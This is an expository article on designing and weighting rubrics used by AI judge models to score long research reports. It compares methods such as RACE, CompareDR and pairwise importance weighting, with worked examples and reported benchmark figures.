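| Content validity: over-specification | Redundant criteria | "The prose is clear" and "The text is easy to understand" |
| Content validity: misspecification | Hackable criterion, which a writer can satisfy with padding | "Contains at least 20 statistics" |
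| Content validity: misspecification | Misaligned criterion, which grades a different task | "Advises the reader on saving for retirement" |
| Content validity: miscalibration | Miscalibrated weighting | Headings count for more than the demand forecast |

Rewording a criterion so that judges agree on it can also make it easy to cheat, as when a writer replaces "comprehensive" with "contains at least 20 statistics." The five areas in the social media rubric carry the same risk. A minimum number is safer when the criterion also specifies what each item must do, such as support a separate part of the forecast.

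The definition of redundancy is also useful because it doesn't count criteria as redundant merely for depending on one another, as did the five that all needed the price of Plan A. Aich and colleagues suggest asking whether anything would go unmeasured if a criterion were removed. If only the distribution of points would change, the criterion is redundant.

Aich and colleagues tested whether a model can identify what is wrong with a rubric. From 60 rubrics written by human experts, they made 480 damaged versions, each with one failure mode introduced into half of its criteria. They left out miscalibrated weighting. They then showed the damaged rubrics and the originals to Claude Opus 4.8, which had to name the failure mode or answer "none". It was right 56.7% of the time. It called far too many rubrics misaligned, recognized only 18% of the sound ones as sound, and missed all 60 cases of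 ungrounded verification.

A simple statistical classifier did better, with 75.0% accuracy. It used 17 measurements of each rubric, such as how many simulated experts considered its criteria essential. But the comparison favored the classifier, which was given the change in each measurement from the undamaged original, while Claude saw only one version. The classifier also never had to recognize a sound rubric. In practice, an evaluator usually has no perfect original to compare with, so neither figure is strong evidence of how well an automatic check would work on a new draft.

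When the researchers merged pairs of criteria, the rubric got worse, but the average relevance of its criteria rose because each now touched on more of the task. Choosing between rubric drafts by average relevance therefore tends to favor bundled criteria, so it's worth checking the number of criteria as well.

### Criteria that separate good reports from bad ones

A criterion can be clear and relevant but useless for comparing reports if every report gets the same score on it. Qian and colleagues examined two properties of criteria on 750 pairs of answers. *Discrimination* is how much one judge's scores on a criterion differ between the two answers. *Stability* is how little two judges' scores on a criterion differ for the same answer.

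The researchers first tried instructing the model to write valid, discriminating and stable criteria. They also tried selecting criteria for these qualities. For each request, a model produced a pool of alternative wordings, and two judges applied them to six trial answers ranging from strong to weak. The researchers kept the wordings that separated the answers best and on which the judges agreed most. The final test did not use the trial answers.

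| How the model produced the criteria | Discrimination (higher is better) | Variation between judges (lower is better) | Invalid criteria | Picked the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 0.5105 | 0.2749 | Not applicable | 48.07% |
| Instruction to be discriminating and stable | 0.5207 | 0.2726 | 0% | 48.44% |
| Selection on trial answers | 0.5450 | 0.2510 | 17.84% | 49.00% |
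| Check for validity, then selection | 0.5295 | 0.2626 | 0% | 49.93% |

The instruction improved discrimination by only 2% and reduced the variation between judges by less than 1%. Selection improved both by about 7 to 9%, but 17.84% of the selected criteria failed basic validity checks, such as relevance to the task. This danger is predictable, because a criterion such as answer length may separate strong answers from weak ones and be easy for judges to agree on, even if the user doesn't care about length. Removing invalid wordings before selection solved the problem. It kept a little over half of the gains by Qian and colleagues' figures, though they describe this as most of them.

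In the last column, none of the four methods did better than chance at choosing between two answers. This may be partly because discrimination, as defined here, ignores direction. A criterion that consistently gives the worse answer more points discriminates just as well as one that favours the better answer. Anyone selecting criteria on trial reports should therefore have people rank the reports first and check that the better ones get higher scores. They also shouldn't discard a criterion just because all the trial reports meet it, since a later report might not.

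### Yes/no, three levels or 0 to 10

The scale should fit the criterion. Two levels may be enough for checking whether a report gives the number of people over 65 in each decade. The quality of an argument varies by degree, so a yes/no verdict would give a weak argument and an excellent one the same score if both pass.

Sharma and colleagues compared scoring criteria on two levels and on three. Judges marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied (for half the credit) or not satisfied. For the two-level version, the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". Nine annotators provided the human verdicts on 303 reports by three systems.

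| Judge | Agreement with people, three levels | Agreement with people, two levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.538–0.553 | 0.717–0.732 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.527–0.532 | 0.718–0.742 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.557–0.567 | 0.721–0.760 |

The ranges cover reports from the three systems. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish reports. The added ambiguity is plausible, but the gap of nearly 0.2 exaggerates it. Merging two verdicts automatically removed every disagreement between them. Guessing is also more successful with fewer options: if all verdicts were equally common, random guesses would score about 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two. A fairer test would put a new yes/no question to both the judges and the annotators.

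The choice of scale didn't affect the ranking of the three systems. Gemini's agent scored 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without, OpenAI's scored 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity's scored 56.6% and 48.7%. An evaluator who only wants a ranking can probably use two levels for factual criteria and avoid many arguments about what "partially" means. Partial credit may still help a developer improve a system by showing which requirements its reports half meet.

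RACE's 0 to 10 scale allows much finer distinctions, but its level descriptions are the same for every criterion. A score from 6 to 8 always means that the report largely meets the requirement and has notable strengths. Wu and colleagues use a 1 to 5 scale and describe the levels separately for each criterion. This takes more writing, but a judge doesn't have to work out what "notable strengths" would mean in, say, a population table.

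### One call or many, and very long reports

RACE's judge handles both reports and every criterion in a single call. The judge for *ResearchRubrics* considers only one criterion per call. It must quote passages that support its verdict and list whatever is missing, which makes mistakes easier to find. (The prompt also shows the judge the criterion's weight. It would be safer to hide this, because a judge doesn't need to know how much a requirement counts to decide whether a report meets it.)

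Using a separate call for each criterion takes more tokens, the word fragments that models read, because the judge has to reread the report each time. Gemini's reports in the study averaged about 12,000 tokens, and each request had about 26 criteria, so the judge would read roughly 310,000 tokens per report, compared with about 24,000 for two such reports in one call. Neither team tested both arrangements on the same reports, so it isn't clear how much the extra reading improves accuracy. One call per dimension is a reasonable compromise because the judge can focus on a few related criteria without rereading the report for every criterion.

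Sharma and colleagues studied reports of up to 18,824 words and found that, within each system, longer reports tended to score slightly higher, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.28. Longer reports may contain more of what the criteria require, or the judge may favour length even when it is checking a specific item. Sharma and colleagues point out that separating these explanations would take an experiment that varies the length and keeps the information constant.

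A report can also be too long for the evaluation software. One of the older scoring methods that Wu and colleagues tested processes only the first 150,000 characters, which cut off the end of one report and three edited versions of it. Conclusions usually come last, so a truncated report can fail a criterion about its recommendations even though the full report contains them. RACE also risks losing text, but at an earlier stage, because a model has to reproduce the whole report without its citations before the judge sees it. An evaluator should compare the report's length before and after this step and flag any report that has lost text.

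Wu and colleagues have a model map each report's claims and link them to passages, so the judge doesn't have to find everything in a long report. For each comparison, the judge receives the relevant passages. To assess readability, the judge still reads the full reports, since extracts can't show whether a report is repetitive or badly organized.

### Why RACE scores a reference report as well

*DeepResearch Bench* found in preliminary experiments that models scoring one report at a time gave uniformly high scores, which hid real differences in quality. Most competent reports "largely meet" most requirements on the scale, so a judge with nothing to compare them with can reasonably give them all 7 or 8. With a second report, the judge can see, for example, that one forecast tests its assumptions and the other doesn't, and score them accordingly.

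Removing the reference report while keeping the same criteria lowered agreement with the experts from 71.33% to 66.56%, or by about 14 pairs in 300. This is a bigger drop than fixed criteria caused. On the 37 tasks where the experts agreed reasonably well with one another, the average rank correlation between RACE's scores and theirs also fell, from 0.59 to 0.51. The reference report therefore has the best evidence of the parts of RACE discussed so far.

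Agreement also fell, to 69.56%, when the team swapped the positions of the reference and the report under evaluation. If the judge always added half a point to whichever report came first, RACE's ranking wouldn't change, because every evaluated report appears in the same position. The fall therefore suggests that the effect of order varies from report to report, although a difference of about five pairs in 300 could also be chance. The usual remedy is to score both orders and average the results, which takes twice as many judge runs.

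A further concern is that Google's research agent wrote the reference reports, in April 2025. The judge was also a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google's agent was one of the systems evaluated, finishing first with 48.88. If the judge gives higher scores to reports that resemble the reference, or to reports in the style of its own model family, this would favour Google's agent. Repeating the scoring with reference reports from another company would test whether the ranking holds.

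### Choosing the judge model

In 2025, *DeepResearch Bench* compared four judge models using the full RACE method. Newer models have since replaced all four.

| Judge model (2025) | Pairwise agreement with experts | Average cost per query |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 71.33% | $0.13 |
| o4-mini | 70.89% | $0.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.78% | $0.47 |
| o3 | 68.11% | $0.37 |

Paying more for a judge didn't reliably improve agreement. OpenAI's small o4-mini came within half a point of Gemini for less than a third of the cost, and did better than OpenAI's larger o3. The best judge also depends on the measure. By rank correlation on the 37 tasks where experts were more consistent, Claude came first with 0.64, ahead of Gemini with 0.59. An evaluator choosing a judge today should run a similar test on current models, including an inexpensive one.

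The test should also cover consistency. Wu and colleagues had three judges compare the same pairs of reports in both orders. GPT-5.5 reversed its verdict in 6.31% of comparisons, a DeepSeek model in 13.02% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 15.29%. In a smaller test with ten tasks, Gemini reversed 20 verdicts on readability, each time choosing whichever report came first. Gemini 2.5 Pro, RACE's original judge, was therefore one of the more order-sensitive models, at least in direct comparisons.

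### Scoring some dimensions singly and comparing others

RACE applies one procedure to all its criteria, but Wu and colleagues argue in *CompareDR* that different qualities need different procedures. A judge needs only the report itself to check whether it covers the years 2020 to 2050, but readability is hard to score without another report for comparison. For criteria that need comparison, the judge compares two reports on the same task, in both orders, and each time chooses one of five levels from clearly worse to clearly better. A statistical model then turns the results of all the pairs into a score for each report.

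To test the method, the team made three edited versions of each of 40 reports: one better, one worse and one of equal quality. Human reviewers confirmed the changes. The evaluator had to classify each version as better, worse or equal. In a control condition, the same judge scored every criterion individually, including those meant for comparison. The table shows how the criteria divide between the two procedures and how often the judgment was right in each condition on the dimension an edit targeted.

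| Dimension | Criteria scored singly | Criteria compared in pairs | Correct with the mixed method | Correct with single scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 669 | 0 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Evidence | 106 | 38 | 8 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 98 | 32 of 56 | 27 of 56 |
| Synthesis | 0 | 67 | 8 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
| Readability | 1 | 120 | 21 of 25 | 6 of 25 |

The mixed method made 20 more correct judgements, 15 of them about readability. This strongly supports comparing reports on readability, but it only weakly supports comparing them on reasoning and gives almost no support for comparing them on synthesis. The edits mostly left facts and coverage alone, so the test provides little evidence about responsiveness. Wu and colleagues also used the test examples to set the threshold for calling two versions equal, which makes both conditions look somewhat better than they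 would on new reports.

On overall quality, the mixed method classified 64.7% of the edited versions correctly and RACE 41.2%, compared with about a third for guessing. The two used different judge models, so the procedure alone doesn't explain the gap. But RACE detected only 12 of the 40 improvements, even with GPT-5.5 as its judge. A developer who makes a modest improvement to a report-writing system might see no change in its RACE score.

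The second test used 80 pairs of reports. For each pair, a human reviewer had stated a preference without seeing machine scores or the systems' names. The mixed method matched 69 of these preferences. GPT-5.5 matched 67 by reading both reports and choosing the better one, without task-specific criteria. The difference of two pairs could easily be due to chance, so the 1,099 criteria in *CompareDR* have not yet been shown to help pick the better of two reports, though a developer can't learn what to fix from a preference alone.

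The human preferences are also a limited standard because the reviewer belonged to the project team, and several of the team's members work at Meituan, the Chinese company that makes LongCat. LongCat ranked second of the nine systems with 82.62, just behind ChatGPT's research agent with 83.08. Hiding the systems' names reduces the risk of favouritism, but independent reviewers would be more convincing.

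Comparing every report with every other also uses many tokens. Nine systems make 36 pairs per task, and the main evaluation used a recorded 688 million tokens, or about 1.9 million per report. Most of the comparisons may be unnecessary. In a simulation with seven systems, Wu and colleagues compared a new system's report on each task with two existing reports instead of six. This cut the tokens needed to add the system by an estimated 64% and changed its overall score by an average of only 0.32 points.

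## Setting the weights

A rubric needs weights to set how much each criterion's score counts. Weighting all the criteria equally takes the least work, while the most laborious methods take hundreds of model calls or thousands of labelled judgements.

### Equal weights

Setting equal weights requires no information about the task, but their effect depends heavily on the rubric's structure. Suppose a rubric has 12 criteria for comprehensiveness and 3 for readability. In a flat list, each criterion gets a fifteenth of the score, so comprehensiveness gets 80% in total. In a tree, each dimension gets half the score, divided equally among its criteria.

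| | Flat list | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Each comprehensiveness criterion | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Each readability criterion | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Comprehensiveness in total | 80% | 50% |
| Readability in total | 20% | 50% |

Neither split was chosen based on what the reader needs. The flat list gives more weight to comprehensiveness only because the writer thought of more criteria for it. The tree makes one readability criterion count as much as four comprehensiveness criteria.

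Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the tree version in RubricsTree, a rubric of more than 100 yes/no criteria for AI health assistants. They divide the weight equally at every branching, so a criterion's global weight is

$$W = \frac{1}{n_1} \times \frac{1}{n_2} \times \dots \times \frac{1}{n_K}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of branches at the top of the tree, $n_2$ the number at the next branching on the way down to the criterion, and so on. If the tree splits into four, then three, then five, each criterion at the bottom has a weight of 1/60.

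Zhang and colleagues divided weight equally among branches to avoid the biases of setting weights by hand. But whoever draws the tree still sets the weights, perhaps without noticing. For example, adding a fifth top-level branch to a tree with four cuts the weight of every existing criterion by a fifth, even though nobody has reconsidered how important those criteria are.

RubricsTree also selects only the criteria that suit the user's question and rescales their weights, which can undo the equal division between branches. Suppose two branches each have half the weight, the first with five criteria at 0.10 and the second with two at 0.25. If a question calls for one criterion from the first branch and both from the second, the published formula rescales their weights to 0.17, 0.42 and 0.42. The first branch then has a sixth of the weight instead of half. An evaluator can keep the branches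 equal by selecting the criteria before dividing the weight.

A more obvious weakness of equal weights is that trivial criteria can together outweigh an essential one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two responses to a question about the capital of France. One answers Paris. The other is wrong but scores higher under equal weights because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Equal weights are easier to defend when the criteria are similar in importance and don't overlap.

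### Weights set by people

Someone who understands the request can usually do better. In the *LIFESEARCH* benchmark, the experts who write the criteria also give each one a weight from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Wang and colleagues then divide each weight by the total for the task:

$$\text{global weight} = \frac{\text{weight of the criterion}}{\text{sum of all the weights in the task}}$$

Weighting each criterion separately is quick, and the expert doesn't have to make the weights add up to a fixed total. However, a weight of 1.0 affects the score less than it seems to. A task has about 20 criteria. If the most important one gets 1.0 and the other 19 get 0.5, it is worth 1/10.5, or 9.5%, of the score. If an expert gives almost every criterion 0.8 or more, the weights are nearly equal.

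*LIFESEARCH* also labels each criterion "must have" or "nice to have". The judge sees the label, but it isn't used to calculate the score. An evaluator could use such labels to catch mistakes. If a "must have" criterion has a weight of 0.3 and a "nice to have" criterion has 0.6, the expert has probably misjudged one of them.

*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead sets percentages at each level of a tree and multiplies them down the tree to get the global weights. The benchmark scores AI systems that carry out a whole research project, from reviewing the literature to writing the paper. It gives half the score to running the experiments, because that is when a system tests its claims.

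| Part and its weight | Component | Share of the part | Global weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and planning, 0.3 | Literature review | 20% | 0.06 |
| Design and planning, 0.3 | Research claims | 20% | 0.06 |
| Design and planning, 0.3 | Method design | 30% | 0.09 |
| Design and planning, 0.3 | Experiment planning | 30% | 0.09 |
| Experiments, 0.5 | Module development | 25% | 0.125 |
| Experiments, 0.5 | Code execution | 25% | 0.125 |
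| Experiments, 0.5 | Quality of the results | 25% | 0.125 |
| Experiments, 0.5 | Completion of the claims | 25% | 0.125 |
| Analysis and writing, 0.2 | Analysis of the results | 40% | 0.08 |
| Analysis and writing, 0.2 | Paper writing | 60% | 0.12 |

Nested percentages let the designers decide one small question at a time, and the weight of each part of the rubric no longer depends on how many items it contains. The experiments account for 37 of the rubric's 99 items, so a flat list with equal weights would have given them about 37% of the score instead of 50%.

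With the weights in the last column, ten extra points for paper writing add 1.2 points to the total, while ten extra points for the quality of the experimental results add 1.25. Jiang and colleagues built the benchmark partly because AI systems can write fluent papers about unfinished experiments, so it seems odd to value the writing almost as much as the results. Designers who choose percentages level by level should always calculate the global weights and check whether they would accept the trade-offs they imply.

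The main weakness of both methods is that the weights reflect the opinions of a few people. It helps to have two or three people set weights independently, discuss the biggest differences and average the rest.

### Weights from a model

RACE has a model set new weights for each task, which requires only the text of the request. In *DeepResearch Bench*, the model receives the task, the definitions of the four dimensions and the formula for the total score. It must analyse what matters most for the task and then give four weights that sum to 1. The prompt includes a worked example about the feasibility of investing in suburban charging stations for electric cars. In that example, insight gets 0.35 because the task calls for deep analysis and sound recommendations. Comprehensiveness gets 0.30, instruction following 0.20 and readability 0.15.

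A model may give different numbers each time, so RACE repeats the request and averages the results:

$$W_d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} w_d^{(j)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of trials and $w_d^{(j)}$ is the weight of dimension $d$ in trial $j$. If insight has weights of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 in three trials, its final weight is 0.35. The four averages sum to 1 because the weights in each trial sum to 1.

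Averaging reduces random variation, but it can't correct a bias that appears in every trial. For example, the model might keep giving readability about 0.15 because the prompt's example uses that figure. The prompt does tell the model to learn from the example's reasoning and not just copy its values. An evaluator can check whether this instruction works by comparing the weights across very different tasks. If they hardly change, a fixed set of weights would be simpler and easier to explain.

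For each dimension, the model then writes the criteria and gives them weights that sum to 1. These weights are hard to average over several trials because each trial would produce a different list of criteria. When Yang and colleagues adapted RACE's averaging for their own experiments, they solved this by settling the list first and then asking for the weights several times.

Yang and colleagues object to direct weighting mainly because the model must consider the whole list at once. Setting four dimension weights may be manageable, but weighing 20 criteria is much harder. They cite earlier research in which models rated inconsistently and, when judging several qualities, showed anchoring, where one number influences the next. Some methods therefore ask only for a few broad levels of importance, which requires less precision.

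The model also has no information about the reader beyond the request. The request about Japan's elderly consumers could come from an investor sizing a fund or a company deciding what to sell, and more trials won't show which. The evaluator could add a sentence about the intended reader before asking for weights.

### Comparing the criteria in pairs

Yang and colleagues propose replacing the one large judgement with many small ones. In their method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), a model compares two criteria at a time and decides which one a response should lose more credit for failing. The model also receives the request and the full list of criteria, and it may answer "neutral".

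Because the order of the two criteria can affect the answer, the model considers each pair in both orders. ICW records the results in a table called a comparison matrix, in which the entry $a_{ij}$ compares criterion $i$ with criterion $j$:

$$a_{ij} = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } i \text{ wins in both orders} \\ 1/\alpha & \text{if } j \text{ wins in both orders} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

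The evaluator chooses the ratio $\alpha$ in advance. With a ratio of 2, a criterion judged more important than another should ideally have twice its weight. ICW adapts a method that the mathematician Thomas Saaty published in 1977, in which people also judge how much more important one item is than another. In ICW, the model only picks the more important criterion, since models are less reliable with numbers.

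Suppose the model ranks three criteria for the Japan request. Criterion A (estimates spending in each main sector) beats B (states the assumptions behind the forecast), and both beat C (uses clear headings). With a ratio of 2, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 2 \\ \tfrac12 & 1 & 2 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

No set of weights can match all three comparisons exactly. If A has twice the weight of B, and B has twice the weight of C, then A must have four times the weight of C, but the matrix entry for A compared with C is two. As a compromise, ICW uses the *principal eigenvector*, which is the set of positive weights that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the matrix.

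One way to find it is to start with equal weights, multiply, rescale the results to sum to 1, and repeat. The first round gives 0.476, 0.333 and 0.190. The second gives 0.496, 0.310 and 0.194. The numbers soon settle at about 0.493 for A, 0.311 for B and 0.196 for C:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 2 \\ \tfrac12 & 1 & 2 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.493 \\ 0.311 \\ 0.196 \end{pmatrix} \approx 3.054 \begin{pmatrix} 0.493 \\ 0.311 \\ 0.196 \end{pmatrix}$$

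A gets about 1.6 times the weight of B and 2.5 times the weight of C. Yang and colleagues prove that the weights keep the model's order as long as its comparisons don't contradict one another.

The multiplier, 3.054, shows how well the comparisons fit together. For $K$ criteria it equals $K$ if they fit perfectly and is larger otherwise. ICW converts it into a *consistency index* and then a *consistency ratio*:

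$$CI = \frac{\lambda_{\max} - K}{K - 1} \qquad\qquad CR = \frac{CI}{RI_K}$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the multiplier and $RI_K$ is the average index for random matrices of the same size, which Saaty gave as 0.58 for three criteria. The example has an index of 0.027 and a ratio of about 0.05, below the limit of 0.1 that users of Saaty's method usually apply.

Now suppose the model's comparisons put A above B, B above C, and C above A. The multiplier rises to 3.5, the index to 0.25 and the ratio to about 0.43. All three weights are equal because each item wins one comparison and loses one. When the ratio is above a chosen threshold, ICW shows the model its earlier verdicts and reasons and has it compare every pair again. It keeps the new matrix only if the ratio is lower.

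A low ratio doesn't mean the weights are right. A model that answers "neutral" every time is perfectly consistent and produces equal weights, and one that consistently ranks headings above forecasts would also get a low ratio.

The ratio $\alpha$, not the model, determines how spread out the weights are. With a ratio of 3 instead of 2, the same ranking gives 0.584, 0.281 and 0.135. Under the formula, the largest weight is always less than $\alpha^2$ times the smallest. With a ratio of 2, an essential criterion therefore counts less than four times as much as a trivial one, and among 20 criteria it can make up at most about 17% of the score. Yang and colleagues found that their results changed little once $\alpha$ was 2 or more, but they tested which of two responses scores higher, not whether the weights look sensible.

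The ICW prompt also includes rules for judging importance. Criteria based on explicit instructions in the request rank above those about general quality, and the model should prefer one criterion to another only if the request gives a reason. This makes sense for a request with strict formatting rules. But many important criteria for research reports concern things the user didn't mention, so anyone using ICW for such reports should probably change these rules.

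ICW improved accuracy over equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on six benchmarks, which mostly contain responses shorter than research reports. Each round takes $K(K-1)$ model calls for $K$ criteria, which is manageable for short rubrics (6 calls for three criteria) but grows quickly (380 for 20). In the experiments, ICW used about 40,000 to 186,000 GPT-4.1 input tokens per request. The same weights then apply to every response to that request, so scoring more systems requires no extra calls to set weights.

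A tree would reduce the number of calls. With four dimensions of five criteria each, a model could compare the dimensions and then compare criteria only within each dimension. This would take 12 + 4 × 20 = 92 calls instead of 380. An expert who judged each pair once would need only 46 comparisons, which might take less than an hour. Yang and colleagues also suggest using comparisons from experts in fields such as healthcare, where a model may not know enough to judge what matters.

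### Weights from score data

People and models can judge how *important* a criterion is before anyone has written a report. Once the evaluator has scores for some reports, they can also check whether the criterion is *distinct*, meaning that it separates the reports in a way the other criteria don't, and whether it is *reliable*, meaning that the judge's verdicts on it are dependable. A criterion often has some of these properties but not others, as in these invented cases for the Japan request.

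| Criterion | Important? | Distinct? | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the number of people over 65 in each decade | Yes, the forecast depends on it | No, if every report includes it | Yes, it is easy to check |
| Explains how changing habits would affect demand | Yes | Yes, if only some reports do | Less so, since judges may disagree about what counts as an explanation |
| Uses clear headings | Not very | Yes, if the reports differ | Yes |

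**Overlap.** Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, reduce the weight of criteria that rise and fall together. They call their whole method for writing and weighting rubrics RRD. They show that the rubric's risk of preferring the worse response has an upper limit, which falls as this quantity rises:

$$\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

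Here $w$ is the list of weights, $\mu$ measures how well each criterion identifies the better response, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the criteria vary and how far they vary together. The fraction divides the useful signal by the noise. If two criteria tend to be wrong in the same cases, giving both large weights increases the noise.

Estimating $\mu$ would require people to say which responses are better, but $\Sigma$ requires only scores. RRD therefore transforms the scores so that they are no longer correlated, a step called *whitening*, and weights the transformed scores equally. In terms of the original criteria, the weights are

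$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. Suppose three criteria vary equally, the first two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is unrelated to either. The weights are about 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, so the related pair has 60% of the score instead of 67%.

This correction is fairly mild. Even if the first two criteria were almost identical, together they would still count about 1.4 times as much as the third. Removing one of them would fix the problem completely, and RRD has a separate step for removing duplicates. Whitening is more useful for criteria that overlap but are each worth keeping.

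As a side effect, whitening also gives more weight to criteria whose scores vary less, unless the evaluator first rescales the criteria to have the same spread. For example, a yes/no criterion that 95% of responses satisfy would get more than twice the weight of an unrelated one that half of them satisfy.

The method needs many scored responses, since 20 criteria have 190 pairwise correlations. With only eight responses, the covariance matrix would have no inverse, and the calculation would fail without further assumptions. Most importantly, $\Sigma$ contains no information about what the reader needs. Shen and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because asking a model for weights works only if one criterion clearly dominates and the model can identify it. This claim seems too strong, since a rough idea of importance could still help when several criteria matter.

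**Separating the current responses.** Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, developed their method for training, where a model writes eight responses to the same request and learns from the differences between them. A judge compares every pair of responses on every criterion, and each response gets a win rate for each criterion. The method rescales the win rates on each criterion to run from 0 to 1 and calculates

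$$d_k = \sigma_k \sum_{\ell \neq k} (1 - \rho_{k\ell})$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the rescaled win rates on criterion $k$, and $\rho_{k\ell}$ is their correlation with those on criterion $\ell$. Dividing each $d_k$ by the total gives the data weights. A criterion gets a large weight if it separates the responses in a way that the others don't. If all the responses tie on it, it gets a weight of zero.

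This suits training because a criterion on which all the responses tie gives the model nothing to learn from. But it would be a poor way to weight a rubric for readers, who may care a lot about something that every report gets right. MatrixReward therefore mixes the data weights with importance weights from the model that wrote the rubric, in proportions it calculates separately for each group of responses.

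Suppose criteria A, B and C have the importance weights from the pairwise example: 0.493, 0.311 and 0.196. All the reports tie on A, while B and C separate them equally well, so the data weights are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The formula gives the data weights 60% of the mixture, so the final weights are 0.198, 0.424 and 0.378. A, the most important criterion, now has the smallest weight. Adding a report that failed A would change the weights, so a report's score would depend on which other reports were in the group.

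Rescaling can also exaggerate tiny differences. Eight responses make 28 pairs. If all but one of those pairs tie on a criterion, its standard deviation after rescaling is 0.25, compared with only 0.33 for a criterion that ranks all eight responses from best to worst. A single mistaken verdict could therefore give a lot of weight to a criterion that barely distinguishes the responses.

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of verdicts that the judge might easily have reversed. The judge answers each yes/no criterion six times, using prompts with different wording but the same meaning. If all six answers are yes, the verdict is probably firm. If only four are yes, the wording of the prompt may have decided the result.

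To turn this into a weight, Pan and colleagues use about 2,000 earlier judgements for which the right answer is known. For each one, they measure the distance between the judge's average answer and the right answer. If five of six answers were yes (an average of 0.83) and the right answer was yes, the distance is 0.17. The raw weight of a new verdict is

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of earlier distances at least as large as the new one}}{1 + \text{number of earlier judgements}}$$

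For the new verdict, the distance is measured from the judge's average to its own majority answer, because the correct answer is unknown. Dividing the raw weights by their total makes them sum to 1. The method is a form of conformal calibration, a statistical technique that measures uncertainty by comparing a new case with past ones.

A unanimous verdict always gets a raw weight of 1. If 500 of the 2,000 earlier distances were 0.17 or more, a verdict with one dissenting answer out of six would get 501/2001, or about 0.25. That reduction seems harsh for a single dissent, although the exact figure depends on the earlier judgements.

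Pan and colleagues prove that a correct verdict rarely gets a very low raw weight. For example, the chance that a verdict is correct and still gets 0.1 or less is at most 10%. The proof assumes that the earlier judgements are similar to the new ones, so an evaluator of research reports would need labelled judgements of research reports. The method also doesn't protect against a judge that is unanimously wrong, since its verdict gets full weight.

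A larger problem for comparing reports is that two reports on the same task may be scored with different weights, because the judge was unsure about different criteria. Formatting is also easier to judge than insight, so the method tends to shift weight toward less important qualities. An evaluator could instead keep the original weights and use uncertain verdicts as a sign that a criterion needs clearer wording or a human decision.

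A benchmark's weights should depend only on how important each criterion is. Data on overlap and reliability can then guide changes to the criteria. If a weight combines all three properties, nobody can tell whether it is small because readers don't need the criterion, another criterion covers it, or the judge scores it unreliably.

### Checking the weights against a panel

Reading through the criteria won't reveal a badly chosen set of weights. Aich and colleagues moved weight between criteria without changing a word of the text, and 16 of their 17 general measures of rubric quality didn't respond. They recommend comparing the weights with the opinions of a panel. Each member says whether each criterion is essential, and the *content validity ratio*, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975, summarizes the votes:

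$$CVR = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the panel and $n_e$ is the number of panelists who call the criterion essential. The ratio runs from −1 if no panelist calls it essential to 1 if they all do. The evaluator then calculates the rank correlation between the ratios and the weights. It is close to 1 if both rank the criteria in nearly the same order and negative if the orders tend to be opposite.

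This table applies the check to the small rubric for the Japan request, with invented votes from a panel of five.

| Criterion | Global weight | "Essential" votes | CVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the number of people over 65 in each decade | 0.30 | 2 | −0.2 |
| States the assumptions behind the forecast | 0.20 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Estimates spending in each main sector | 0.18 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Discusses how spending habits may change | 0.12 | 1 | −0.6 |
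| Tests how far the forecast moves when they change | 0.10 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Separates groups of consumers with different needs | 0.10 | 0 | −1.0 |

The rank correlation is 0.41, so the weights only loosely follow the panel's order. The main disagreement is about the population figures, which have the largest weight although most of the panel don't consider them essential. The panel may think an investor can look these figures up elsewhere, or may have overlooked how much the forecast depends on them. The evaluator should ask the panel why before changing the weight.

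Aich and colleagues add two measures that depend on the size of the weights, not just their order. The *core weight share* is the total weight of the criteria that a majority calls essential. In this example, it is only 0.48. *Failure score retention* is the highest score a report can get after failing one of those criteria. Here it is 90%, the score of a report that meets every other criterion but doesn't test its forecast.

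They applied these checks to 60 rubrics that human experts had written for professional and programming tasks. They could calculate the rank correlation for 48 of them. It averaged only 0.195 and was negative in 10. The core weight share averaged 0.835, so most of the weight went to essential criteria, but a response could typically fail one of these and still keep 95% of the score.

The low correlations may be due to the panel as much as to the weights. The panel consisted of five expert characters that GPT-5.5 made up for each task, such as a cardiologist and a paramedic for a task about emergency heart care. One model played all five roles, so their opinions weren't independent. The human experts may also have known things about the tasks that the model didn't.

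The ten negative results also need caution because rank correlations are unstable for short lists. With ten criteria, chance alone typically shifts the correlation by about 0.3 in either direction, and the published statistics imply that the 48 correlations varied by about the same amount. Around ten negative results would therefore be unsurprising even if every expert's weights had only roughly agreed with the panel's. The average correlation is stronger evidence of a weak match overall than a single negative result is that an expert reversed the panel's priorities.

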